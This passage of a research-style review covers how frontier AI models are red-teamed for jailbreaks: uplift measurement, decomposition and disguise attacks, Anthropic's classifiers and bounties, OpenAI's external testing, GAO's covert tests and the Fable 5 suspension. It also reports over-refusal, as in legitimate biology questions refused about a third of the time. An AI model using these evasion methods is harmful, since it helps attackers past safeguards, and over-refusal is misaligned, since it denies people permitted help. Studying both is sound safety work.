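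Newer tests show equally wide differences between models under attack. *A Safety Report* tested attacks that combine images and text. GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 97.24% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL fell to about 60% on one of the test sets. FAR.AI found a similar split among the 2026 models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* extends tests of chemical and biological safeguards to 54 models. Some developers have made it much harder for disguised requests to succeed, so the large drops in the older tests are not inevitable.

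### Over-refusal in the tests

A model could pass every test described so far by refusing everything. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tries to account for this in its Safety Index, launched in December 2026 with results for 56 models. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Each model's score depends on how many harmful requests it refuses and how many harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

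A combined score is more convenient for a customer choosing between models than for a developer choosing what to fix. If refusals count twice as much as answers, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, and a model with 90% on both would score 90. The first model's developer should probably work on over-refusal and the second's on refusals, though the scores are almost the same. Results on plain and disguised requests can offset each other in the same way, so comparing them requires the separate test results.

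Scale AI's *Fortress*, a public test, has more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt. It scores separately how readily a model gives harmful answers and how often it refuses the harmless prompts. A developer that makes its model stricter can therefore see whether the model has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or has only become more cautious. Scale AI has published only 500 of the adversarial prompts, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the rest.

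Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This avoids arguments about what the right answer is, but it probably understates how serious over-refusal is in areas such as penetration testing, where honest and criminal requests can be identical. Artificial Analysis plans to cover nonconsensual sexual images in a later version, so the first version would not have revealed Grok's failure with photographs, which involved plain requests.

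The categories come from a list of risks drawn up by NVIDIA and Microsoft. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes a set of tools that NVIDIA released on the same day, with shared risk definitions, tests, and additional training to correct the weaknesses the tests reveal. The tools should help small developers, who won't have to build their own. They may also improve scores faster on listed harms than on unlisted ones.

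### The source of a refusal

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters the developers have added, and runs open-weight models on its own computers without filters. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker would face, since someone who downloads a model has no reason to install a filter. But a commercial model may score well because of a separate filter that reads its messages, so the results don't fairly compare refusal training. Artificial Analysis therefore distinguishes refusals by the model itself from blocks by the provider's interface.

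Whether the model or its filter blocks disguised requests affects what a developer should do next. A developer can adjust a filter without retraining the main model, but the filter protects only the services it is attached to. If the model answers most disguised requests and the filter catches them, the developer depends heavily on the filter, and a jailbreak that gets past it faces few other safeguards.

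*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) shows how easily a tester can credit the wrong safeguard. In an invented example, a provider refuses 60 of 100 risky biology questions and 10 of 100 harmless questions on the same topics. A customer then adds a filter, which blocks another 20 of each. The whole system now blocks 80 risky questions and 30 harmless ones. The gap is still 50, because the filter blocked as many harmless questions as risky ones, but the customer may take that gap as evidence that the filter is good at telling the two apart.

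Mahato found something similar when he paired each of two models with each of three added safeguards. Two of the six combinations met his standard for telling risky questions from harmless ones. Both used a Claude Opus model, and the provider's own refusals produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points between the two kinds of question. The added safeguard reduced this gap by 4.3 points in one combination and left it unchanged in the other.

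The refusals that produced this gap also extended to legitimate biology questions. In one set of such questions, the provider refused 33.1% of those put to Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% of those put to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none of those put to Gemini 3.5 or OpenAI's o4-mini. The set is meant to measure over-refusal, so it presumably contains many questions that sound dangerous, which would help explain why these rates are so far above the 0.05% of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged in their trial. Still, a working biologist might ask these questions. When Fable 5 launched, Opus 4.8 also took over blocked requests, so a biologist whose question was blocked by Fable's classifiers could easily be refused again.

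Mahato then tested two of the Opus combinations on 104 new pairs of questions. Each pair had one harmless question and one that a model should refuse. Both combinations still intervened, by refusing, cutting or adding a warning, more often on the questions that a model should refuse. But Mahato had decided beforehand that a system should intervene on no more than 20% of the harmless questions, and he could not rule out rates as high as 52% for one combination and 41% for the other.

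A developer may be tempted to deal with disguised requests by refusing anything that resembles them. In biology, this would make models refuse more legitimate questions from specialists, whose questions are already refused at a high rate. That is a reason to prefer vetted access for biologists over a stricter rule for everyone, whichever kind of misuse the developer is trying to prevent. Mahato did not measure whether the refusals prevented any harm, and the models that refused no legitimate questions may have had weaker safeguards.

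### The quality of disguised answers

A disguise can get a request past a model's refusal but also make the answer vague or mistaken. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. A high tax would be a reason to guard against plain requests first, because users who had to disguise their requests would get worse help even when the disguise worked.

Golchin and Wetter counted an attack as successful only if a language model judged the answer to be practical as well as unsafe. This excludes obviously useless answers, but plausible answers that would fail in practice may still pass. Mahato looked for automated judges that could reliably measure how much useful detail a biology answer contained. He collected 7,200 judgements from three families of models, and none met the standards he had set in advance. The success rates of almost 90% in Golchin and Wetter's tests are therefore best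 read as the share of answers that another model rated as useful.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty because a program can check the answers. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, the best jailbreak got Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 88.7% of the questions correctly. Refusals and mistakes together accounted for only about 11% of the questions, so the jailbreak tax on this model cannot have been large. The same calculation gives no useful limit for GPT-5, because it did not answer more than 80% of the questions correctly, and most of those failures may have been refusals.

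Decomposition also seems to reduce accuracy. It obtained fewer correct answers than the best jailbreak did on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, the two models that refused least. The attacker in these tests used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to combine the partial answers, and that step probably lost some accuracy. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the harmless-looking parts but hardly any of the whole questions, and despite the loss, decomposition obtained almost three times as many correct answers from it as the best jailbreak did.

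Choosing the right option from a list is much easier than writing a procedure that works, so disguising a request may reduce the quality of the answers a real attacker would want by more than it did in the test. No one independently verified the answers to the questions either. Brown and colleagues accepted an answer as correct when three capable models agreed on it, but all three could make the same mistake.

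The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, looked at complete attack plans instead of single answers. Its November 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the tests triggered safeguards on all four, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

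GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable", though the chatbots' answers contained errors. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, physical barriers a chatbot overlooked, and a proposed date on which the targeted event was not taking place. An attacker might miss such errors, though a careful one would probably notice them. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so judging the plans is not the same as judging the chatbots' answers. OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated the two.

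The tests support the view that refusals alone delay a determined person by hours. They do not show how long a novice would need, and GAO acknowledged that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to draw statistical conclusions or compare the chatbots.

The companies replied that their safeguards had improved since the spring. OpenAI gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 of the answers under review, and found that the model generally refused more of them or gave safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has checked this result. Even if it is right, repeating old requests probably makes the new model look safer than it is, because an investigator who was refused would have tried a different request.

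According to IBTimes UK, one company suspended a GAO investigator's account over the suspicious conversations, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether this was for safety or by mistake. Such monitoring can still stop a project that takes months, but here the companies acted too late to prevent the investigators from getting what they wanted.

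### Uplift over other tools

Anthropic also questioned whether GAO's tests showed any advantage over an internet search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its investigation's scope. A successful attack shows that a safeguard failed, but without such a comparison it doesn't show that the failure made anyone more dangerous.

Brown and colleagues build the comparison into their definition of uplift:

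uplift = share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model − share completed with a weak, unsafe model

The strong model has safeguards, and the attacker may use a jailbreak or decomposition to get past them. The weak model answers any request but is less capable. If an attacker completes 60% of the tasks with the strong model and 55% with the weak one, the attack success rate is high, but the uplift is only 5 percentage points.

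Much of the apparent danger on the older test sets may disappear after subtracting what an attacker could get elsewhere. Brown and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak on the parts of HarmBench on chemical and biological harm and cybercrime, and most models, including weak ones, scored above 80%. An attacker could therefore have got most of those answers from a free model. Golchin and Wetter's 79.10% on HarmBench shows that developers' safeguards are easy to get round, but it probably overstates how much extra harm would follow.

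To measure uplift, Brown and colleagues needed questions that weak models could not answer and that strong models could answer but would refuse. They had GPT-4.1 generate 4,800 candidates. Three capable models gave the same answers to 4,042 of these, and safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. Only 50 biology questions, about 1% of the original candidates, were also hard enough that weak models got them wrong in at least four of five runs.

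This last condition means that the weak models' score was at most about 20%. Against a baseline of 20%, asking GPT-5 directly gave an uplift of about −19 points, because it refused so often that an attacker would have done better with the weak model. Decomposition raised the uplift to about 31 points. When a model refuses this consistently, any uplift on hard questions has to come from disguised requests, so blocking more plain ones would not reduce it. This supports the earlier argument that developers should not start with plain requests where almost none succeed.

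With Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, direct questions already gave about 45 points of uplift, and decomposition gave about 62. Teaching the model to refuse direct questions, an obvious first step, would not have hindered anyone able to use decomposition. The benefit would have depended entirely on how many people gave up after a refusal, which tests of this kind don't measure.

The size of the uplift also depends on the weak model. Qwen2.5-7B is small enough to run on a good home computer, and newer open-weight models know far more. Brown and colleagues found similar gains from decomposition when they replaced Qwen2.5-7B with several stronger open-weight models. But as open-weight models improve, they will be able to answer more of the 50 questions without help, so any commercial model will add less uplift on those questions. A developer would have to keep replacing the questions with harder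 ones to keep the measurement meaningful.

Brown and colleagues also compared a small model's internal representations of different requests. Jailbreaks resembled the harmful questions that models refuse, but the parts of a decomposed question mostly resembled harmless ones, and more so when the question was split into more parts. This fits the weakness of single-message classifiers described earlier. They got promising results from defences that also consider a user's earlier requests.

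The man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 has been cited as an example of decomposition, which means splitting a harmful request into questions that look harmless. He asked ChatGPT about the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, among other things, but not how to build a bomb. He may not have been hiding anything, since people planning an attack also have ordinary questions. Either way, better refusals of plainly harmful requests would not have changed how ChatGPT handled the question about fireworks.

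None of these benchmarks shows whether a correct answer helps someone do laboratory work. Mahato uses "uplift" to mean the change in benchmark results between two ways of accessing a model, and makes no claim about human ability. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. Models have become considerably more capable since then.

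The result of any such trial depends on which safeguards were active. If novices with a public model do no better than people without it, the model may lack the necessary knowledge, or its safeguards may have blocked the useful answers. A jailbreak could make a large difference, but only in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need a third group using the same model without safeguards. Comparing the two groups that had the model would show how much the safeguards protected against novices, most of whom would probably not disguise their requests.

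## How red-team findings become fixes

Test results reduce misuse only if the developer changes something in response. The idea of collecting attacks to train against is older than ChatGPT. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had people try to get harmful answers out of language models in order to find such answers, measure how often they occurred and make them rarer. They published the attacks for other researchers to use. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the collection as about 38,000 attacks.

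Developers usually responded to such findings with adversarial training. They still have to decide which of thousands of findings are worth fixing, and make sure that each fix also stops attacks nobody has tried yet.

### From a report to a repair

Suppose the bookshop's assistant must never reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a tester reports that it does so when asked to write the detective's retirement speech.

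An engineer first tries to reproduce the result. Language models vary their answers, so one success is weak evidence of how often a request works. If the engineer repeats the request 50 times and it works three times, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary security flaws, which engineers can usually reproduce and explain. When a model gives a harmful answer, Microsoft's testers may not know how likely the request is to work again, why it worked or which other requests would work.

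Someone then has to judge the harm. In the bookshop, they only need to check whether the speech names the murderer. For weapons or hacking, Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models unreliable as judges and brought in specialists. The company also has to decide how urgent the finding is, and for a long time developers had no common scale for this.

The next step is to look for variants. If the assistant also gives away the ending in an obituary or a farewell letter, the weakness extends beyond speeches, and a fix that covers only speeches will soon be bypassed. The variants help the engineer choose whether to change the model's refusal training, a classifier, or the software around them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but retraining the classifier would not have helped because the fault was in the surrounding software, which let through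 up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The engineer then repeats the original attack and its variants on the repaired system. The engineer also tries harmless requests, because an assistant that refused every request for a speech would pass the attack tests. Finally, the attack goes into a permanent test set for future versions.

Developers document these steps unevenly. Anthropic has published how it grades reports, what it changed in its classifiers, and how the new versions performed against attacks and on ordinary traffic. Microsoft says its red team only identifies risks, while its product teams have the resources to fix them. OpenAI keeps sets of difficult requests that it reruns on successive models. It found that GPT-5.4 Thinking generally matched GPT-5.2 Thinking on these but did better on non-violent crime and self-harm. It is a fairly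 safe inference that individual red-team findings end up in those sets. It is also an inference that engineers routinely look for variants before they choose a layer for the fix, since the best descriptions of that step come from research projects. Outsiders mostly have to guess how a company ranks its confirmed findings.

One of the more complete public examples of the cycle from problem to permanent test concerns mental health, not misuse. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted. It compared the default model of 15 August 2025 with the updated one of 3 October, and created new test sets at the same time.

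Red-teaming can be mostly for show if a company announces thousands of hours of testing but doesn't report what it fixed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) accepts that red-teaming can be useful but argues that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

### Microsoft's evidence on simple attacks

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work, and the most relevant to priorities is that attackers seldom need advanced methods. The testers found that requests written by hand often worked as well as attacks that use a model's internal calculations to compute an effective input, and sometimes better. Researchers had paid great attention to these computed attacks, which take a lot of computing and usually require full access to the model,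 which customers of a commercial service don't have. In one operation, a model that accepted both text and pictures usually refused illegal requests in text but was much easier to fool through pictures.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say in what share of operations a simple attack was enough, so their claim rests on the experience of testers rather than a measured rate. Later evidence supports it for harms that developers guard lightly. Golchin and Wetter got most of their requests answered by rewording them, and some of the misusers Google caught needed only a false story. Davies reported that the UK AI Security Institute broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack the institute already knew.

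Simple attacks are enough until a developer defends against them. A trick from a forum would not have worked on the heavily defended model that took the Institute more than seven hours to break, and Davies expects attacks to keep getting more complex in areas where determined people are trying to break the safeguards. A developer can sensibly run simple attacks across every subject and reserve long expert searches for a few.

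Microsoft's red team decides what to test by starting from the possible harm and working back to the ways of causing it. The same model is more dangerous when summarising patients' records, for example, than when helping with short stories. The team skips attacks that a model is too weak to understand, such as encoded text that some small models cannot read. It also tests for harm to people who had no bad intentions. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across harmful content by accident than when somebody deliberately extracts it, which would give some failures on innocent requests higher priority.

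Developers do not expect to finish fixing the weaknesses that red teams find. They aim to repeat rounds of attack and repair, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models, until an attack costs more than it is worth to the attacker.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's work on its classifiers is probably the best-documented case of a developer attacking, repairing and retesting its own safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a method that starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and forbid. For chemical weapons, the allowed items include explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden items include acquiring restricted chemicals.

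The researchers use a model without refusal training to generate thousands of requests and answers that fit each entry on a list of allowed and forbidden content. They translate and paraphrase these and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. A second program generates further attacks. The researchers then train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, together with a pool of harmless conversations. The allowed entries teach the classifiers to recognize harmless chemistry. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can rewrite the list and generate new training data without waiting for real examples of misuse.

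Anthropic tested a prototype through a bounty programme. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

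None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and only nine contained answers to more than six at that level. At full detail, no report covered more than five questions, and the best participant managed six across all their reports. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with more than 30 reports succeeding on the easiest and only four on the hardest. If a developer tested with only one question, the result would therefore depend heavily on which question it chose.

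However, the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues also found that many of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the safeguards. For instance, some very long answers scored well because they happened to mention enough of the expected terms.

Refusal training made very little difference to the participants' disguised requests. On a sample of their prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

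Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing and covered only chemical weapons. In tests with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, its classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This early version added 23% to the computing needed. It refused an extra 0.38% of traffic, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

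For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

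The trial was in some ways easier than real misuse, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out in the laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated the people who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers against the attacks that were working.

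Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the target, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would already show a worrying gap. Whether he is right depends on the harm. Sharma and colleagues treat building a weapon as a series of steps. Based on their best participant, they give an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project takes ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers to all ten. If it takes one step, the chance is 60% and Willison's objection is decisive. Assuming independence also favors the developer, because an attacker could look up the missing steps elsewhere.

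### The 2026 classifiers

Further testing showed that attackers could get past both classifiers by scattering a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text or by having the model disguise its answer. Both methods also made the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This jailbreak tax is large, but the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

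Anthropic built the exchange classifier, which took different input, rather than training the old classifiers on examples of both attacks. It worked better but needed more computing, so two designs that needed less followed. Testers attacked each version in turn. In the table, a break is serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

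| System | Serious breaks | Test queries | Breaks per million queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Before the attacks began, Cunningham and colleagues set the first three systems to refuse about the same small share of a public collection of chats. Otherwise, a version could have looked safer merely by blocking more. The final version refused slightly more real traffic than the two before it, so Anthropic seems to have accepted a few more mistakes in order to use far less computing.

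The trend in breaks is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced three or four serious breaks, so finding only one could be partly luck. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no jailbreak that got all eight answers at half detail. The bounty for the two-stage version had also ended without one, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that relied on its bounty alone would have overestimated that version. Anthropic also had the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI attack various versions.

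### OpenAI's testing with outside bodies

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and work with a user's files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a combination of two earlier products, one for research and one for operating a browser. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with doctorates had 40 hours to test it. OpenAI's network of outside testers submitted 110 attacks, ranging from hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent to attempts to extract biological information. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, though not necessarily all of those concerned weapons. VentureBeat also reports seven universal exploits. FAR.AI was among the outside testers.

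The UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks of the biology safeguards on ChatGPT agent and on GPT-5, which followed in August. OpenAI gave it much more access than an attacker would have: unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the internal monitors. The testers could also have individual safeguards switched off. If an attack fails against the full system but works with the monitor disabled, then the monitor, not the model, was stopping it. Testing the layers separately makes it much easier to choose which one to fix, and it reveals weaknesses that would otherwise stay hidden until someone got past the layer in front.

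Between May and August, the Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to LLMBase. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes in how it enforced its policies, and extra training for its classifiers. These reports may overlap with the seven universal exploits, so adding the two counts could count some vulnerabilities twice.

OpenAI presumably fixed the most serious problems before launch, but the totals do not show which of the 16 attacks above the threshold it had fixed by then. The Institute kept testing after the agent's release on 17 July, so some of its work could only have led to later fixes. A list of fixed attacks also does not show how hard the next one would be to find. If testers find seven universal exploits and the company fixes them all, finding an eighth might take anywhere from an afternoon to a month.

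For GPT-5, even the amount of testing is unclear. CyberScoop cites more than 9,000 hours, from OpenAI's system card, while an OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media it was about 5,000. The two figures may cover different tests. Soon after the release, at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken the model. One outside tester told CyberScoop that GPT-5 did terribly in its scan, no better than some open-source models, although Microsoft's red team had judged the model's safety profile among the strongest of any OpenAI model.

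These verdicts can both be right. Davies has described how a model can look robust in its system card, yet posts soon afterwards show it producing toxic output, because developers defend a few subjects much better than the rest. Someone who scans for every kind of problem will therefore find many that the developer had decided not to fix first.

OpenAI has continued to concentrate its expert testing on areas where a single failure could be very serious. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes red-teaming aimed at advanced cybersecurity and biology, alongside feedback from nearly 200 organisations and people with early access. These early users are more likely than the experts to notice common problems, including over-refusal.

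### Rapid response to new attacks

Testers will always miss something before release, so a developer also needs to repair weaknesses quickly afterwards. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a filter could block a new attack when they had only a few examples of it. They used six kinds of jailbreak against three models of the time, including GPT-4o. For each kind, they gave a language model one successful example and had it write up to 1,000 imitations that made other harmful requests. They then trained an input filter on the imitations and on harmless chats.

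Given one real example of each kind of attack, the filter made attacks of the same kind more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and modified versions that it had not seen more than 15 times less likely. Much of the gain came from the imitations. Without them, about 12% of attacks got through on average, compared with 1.3% when the filter had the full set. The filter refused only slightly more harmless chats than before, though it had trained on chats from the same collection, which probably helped.

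A common objection to fixing reported attacks is that it only teaches a filter to recognise the reports, and this is sometimes correct. One filter that Peng and colleagues tried searched for fixed patterns of text. It did very well on the attacks it had seen but much worse on modified ones. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained the model itself on successful attacks. The improvement did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code, which was one reason they turned to classifiers.

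A fix can cover more than the attack that prompted it, depending on how the developer makes it. Peng's trained filter generalized beyond the original example. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers stopped more than 95% of attacks in a test set that used disguises absent from their training, some of them entirely new. The classifiers also improved as researchers added more training data and more kinds of disguise. The exchange classifier removed a blind spot that many different attacks had relied on, so Anthropic did not have to anticipate each one.

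It is still unclear how well such repairs hold up against people trying to beat them. In Peng's test, the researchers created the modified attacks by changing known methods, and a determined attacker may think of something less closely related. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates, so the filter may have been trained on close copies of its test questions. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system adapts may design attacks around it.

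Permanent test sets have the same weakness, because a model can improve on a fixed list of old attacks without becoming harder to attack. Anthropic reduced this risk by evaluating some of its newer classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work it had never used for training. OpenAI has added simulated users who change what they say in response to the model, so far for mental health and related subjects. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. They found that the datasets often leave out who is using the model and in what setting, and that risks also arise over long conversations and in other languages, so a developer can fix every failure in a dataset and still miss these risks.

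Even a narrow fix has some value, because it stops people who copy a published jailbreak. But someone has to notice the attack first, and Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They also caution, much as Clymer and colleagues did, that rapid response may be inadequate where one harmful answer can do great damage.

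## The Fable 5 suspension and the scales for rating jailbreaks

How fast a developer should respond to a new jailbreak depends on how serious it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed sharply about how serious one jailbreak was, and as a result Claude Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks. Several large developers then began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks, so that they and governments could agree more easily on which ones need urgent attention.

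### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June, and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies largely on unnamed sources, Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening to share a report by its researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which makes its role harder to explain. Amazon told Axios only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

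According to Anthropic's description of the report, the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. People who spoke to Axios described the finding as access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security.

An official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, which are rules that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The controls applied to foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including many of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check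 users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that weeks of negotiations had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's statement that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

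### Two readings of Amazon's report

Anthropic's main defence was that the researchers could have got everything Fable 5 gave them from weaker models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of the single exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only got Fable 5 to answer requests within its safety margin, which were probably harmless.

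These test results come from Anthropic alone, and they depend on how it ran the tests. A model has a much easier task if it is shown the faulty part of a program than if it has to search the whole program, and Anthropic doesn't say which task it set. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Weaker models may have been able to find those flaws, but the same technique might have got Fable 5 to find harder ones. Anthropic's most important claim is probably that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and outsiders can hardly check it.

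Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. She thinks all models need to be able to help defenders in this way. Her outside opinion helps judge whether the requests were ordinary, but it doesn't settle whether weaker models could do the same work or what else the technique might unlock.

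The administration was more worried about the model than about the particular flaws. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. If so, the fact that weaker models could find the same flaws is little comfort, because anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might gain much greater abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of overconfidence and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the issue and that Fable would return, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

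The officials quoted by Axios gave no example of a dangerous task that the technique had enabled. Their concern was a good reason to test the technique further, and promptly, but on the public evidence it seems a weak reason to order a company to withdraw a model within hours.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic, working with the government, trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The level of detail matters as much as the block rate, because someone who keeps trying will probably get one of those answers eventually.

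Both claims rest on Anthropic's word. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic reports only a general verdict from CAISI, not a measurement of the new classifier.

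The drawback was an increase in mistaken blocks during everyday coding. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. The Resilient Cyber article reports that its writer triggered the classifiers while using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks, and that the system switched to Opus 4.8.

If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, this repair would rank low by the formula for the value of a fix, because it prevented almost no harm that attackers couldn't do with help from elsewhere. It also made Fable 5 less useful to honest programmers. Anthropic still had a good reason to make the repair, since it helped get the model back on sale. A developer can therefore fix a jailbreak first because powerful people are worried about it, even if it could do very little damage.

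### Anthropic's draft scale

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it argued that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to work on first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and soon published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

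The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four factors and add up the points to get a provisional level.

Capability gain measures uplift, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. A jailbreak scores the maximum of 4 points if it either produces expert-level work or speeds up experts considerably, and its misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if the model produces many wrong answers and only an expert could pick out the right ones. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other three factors.

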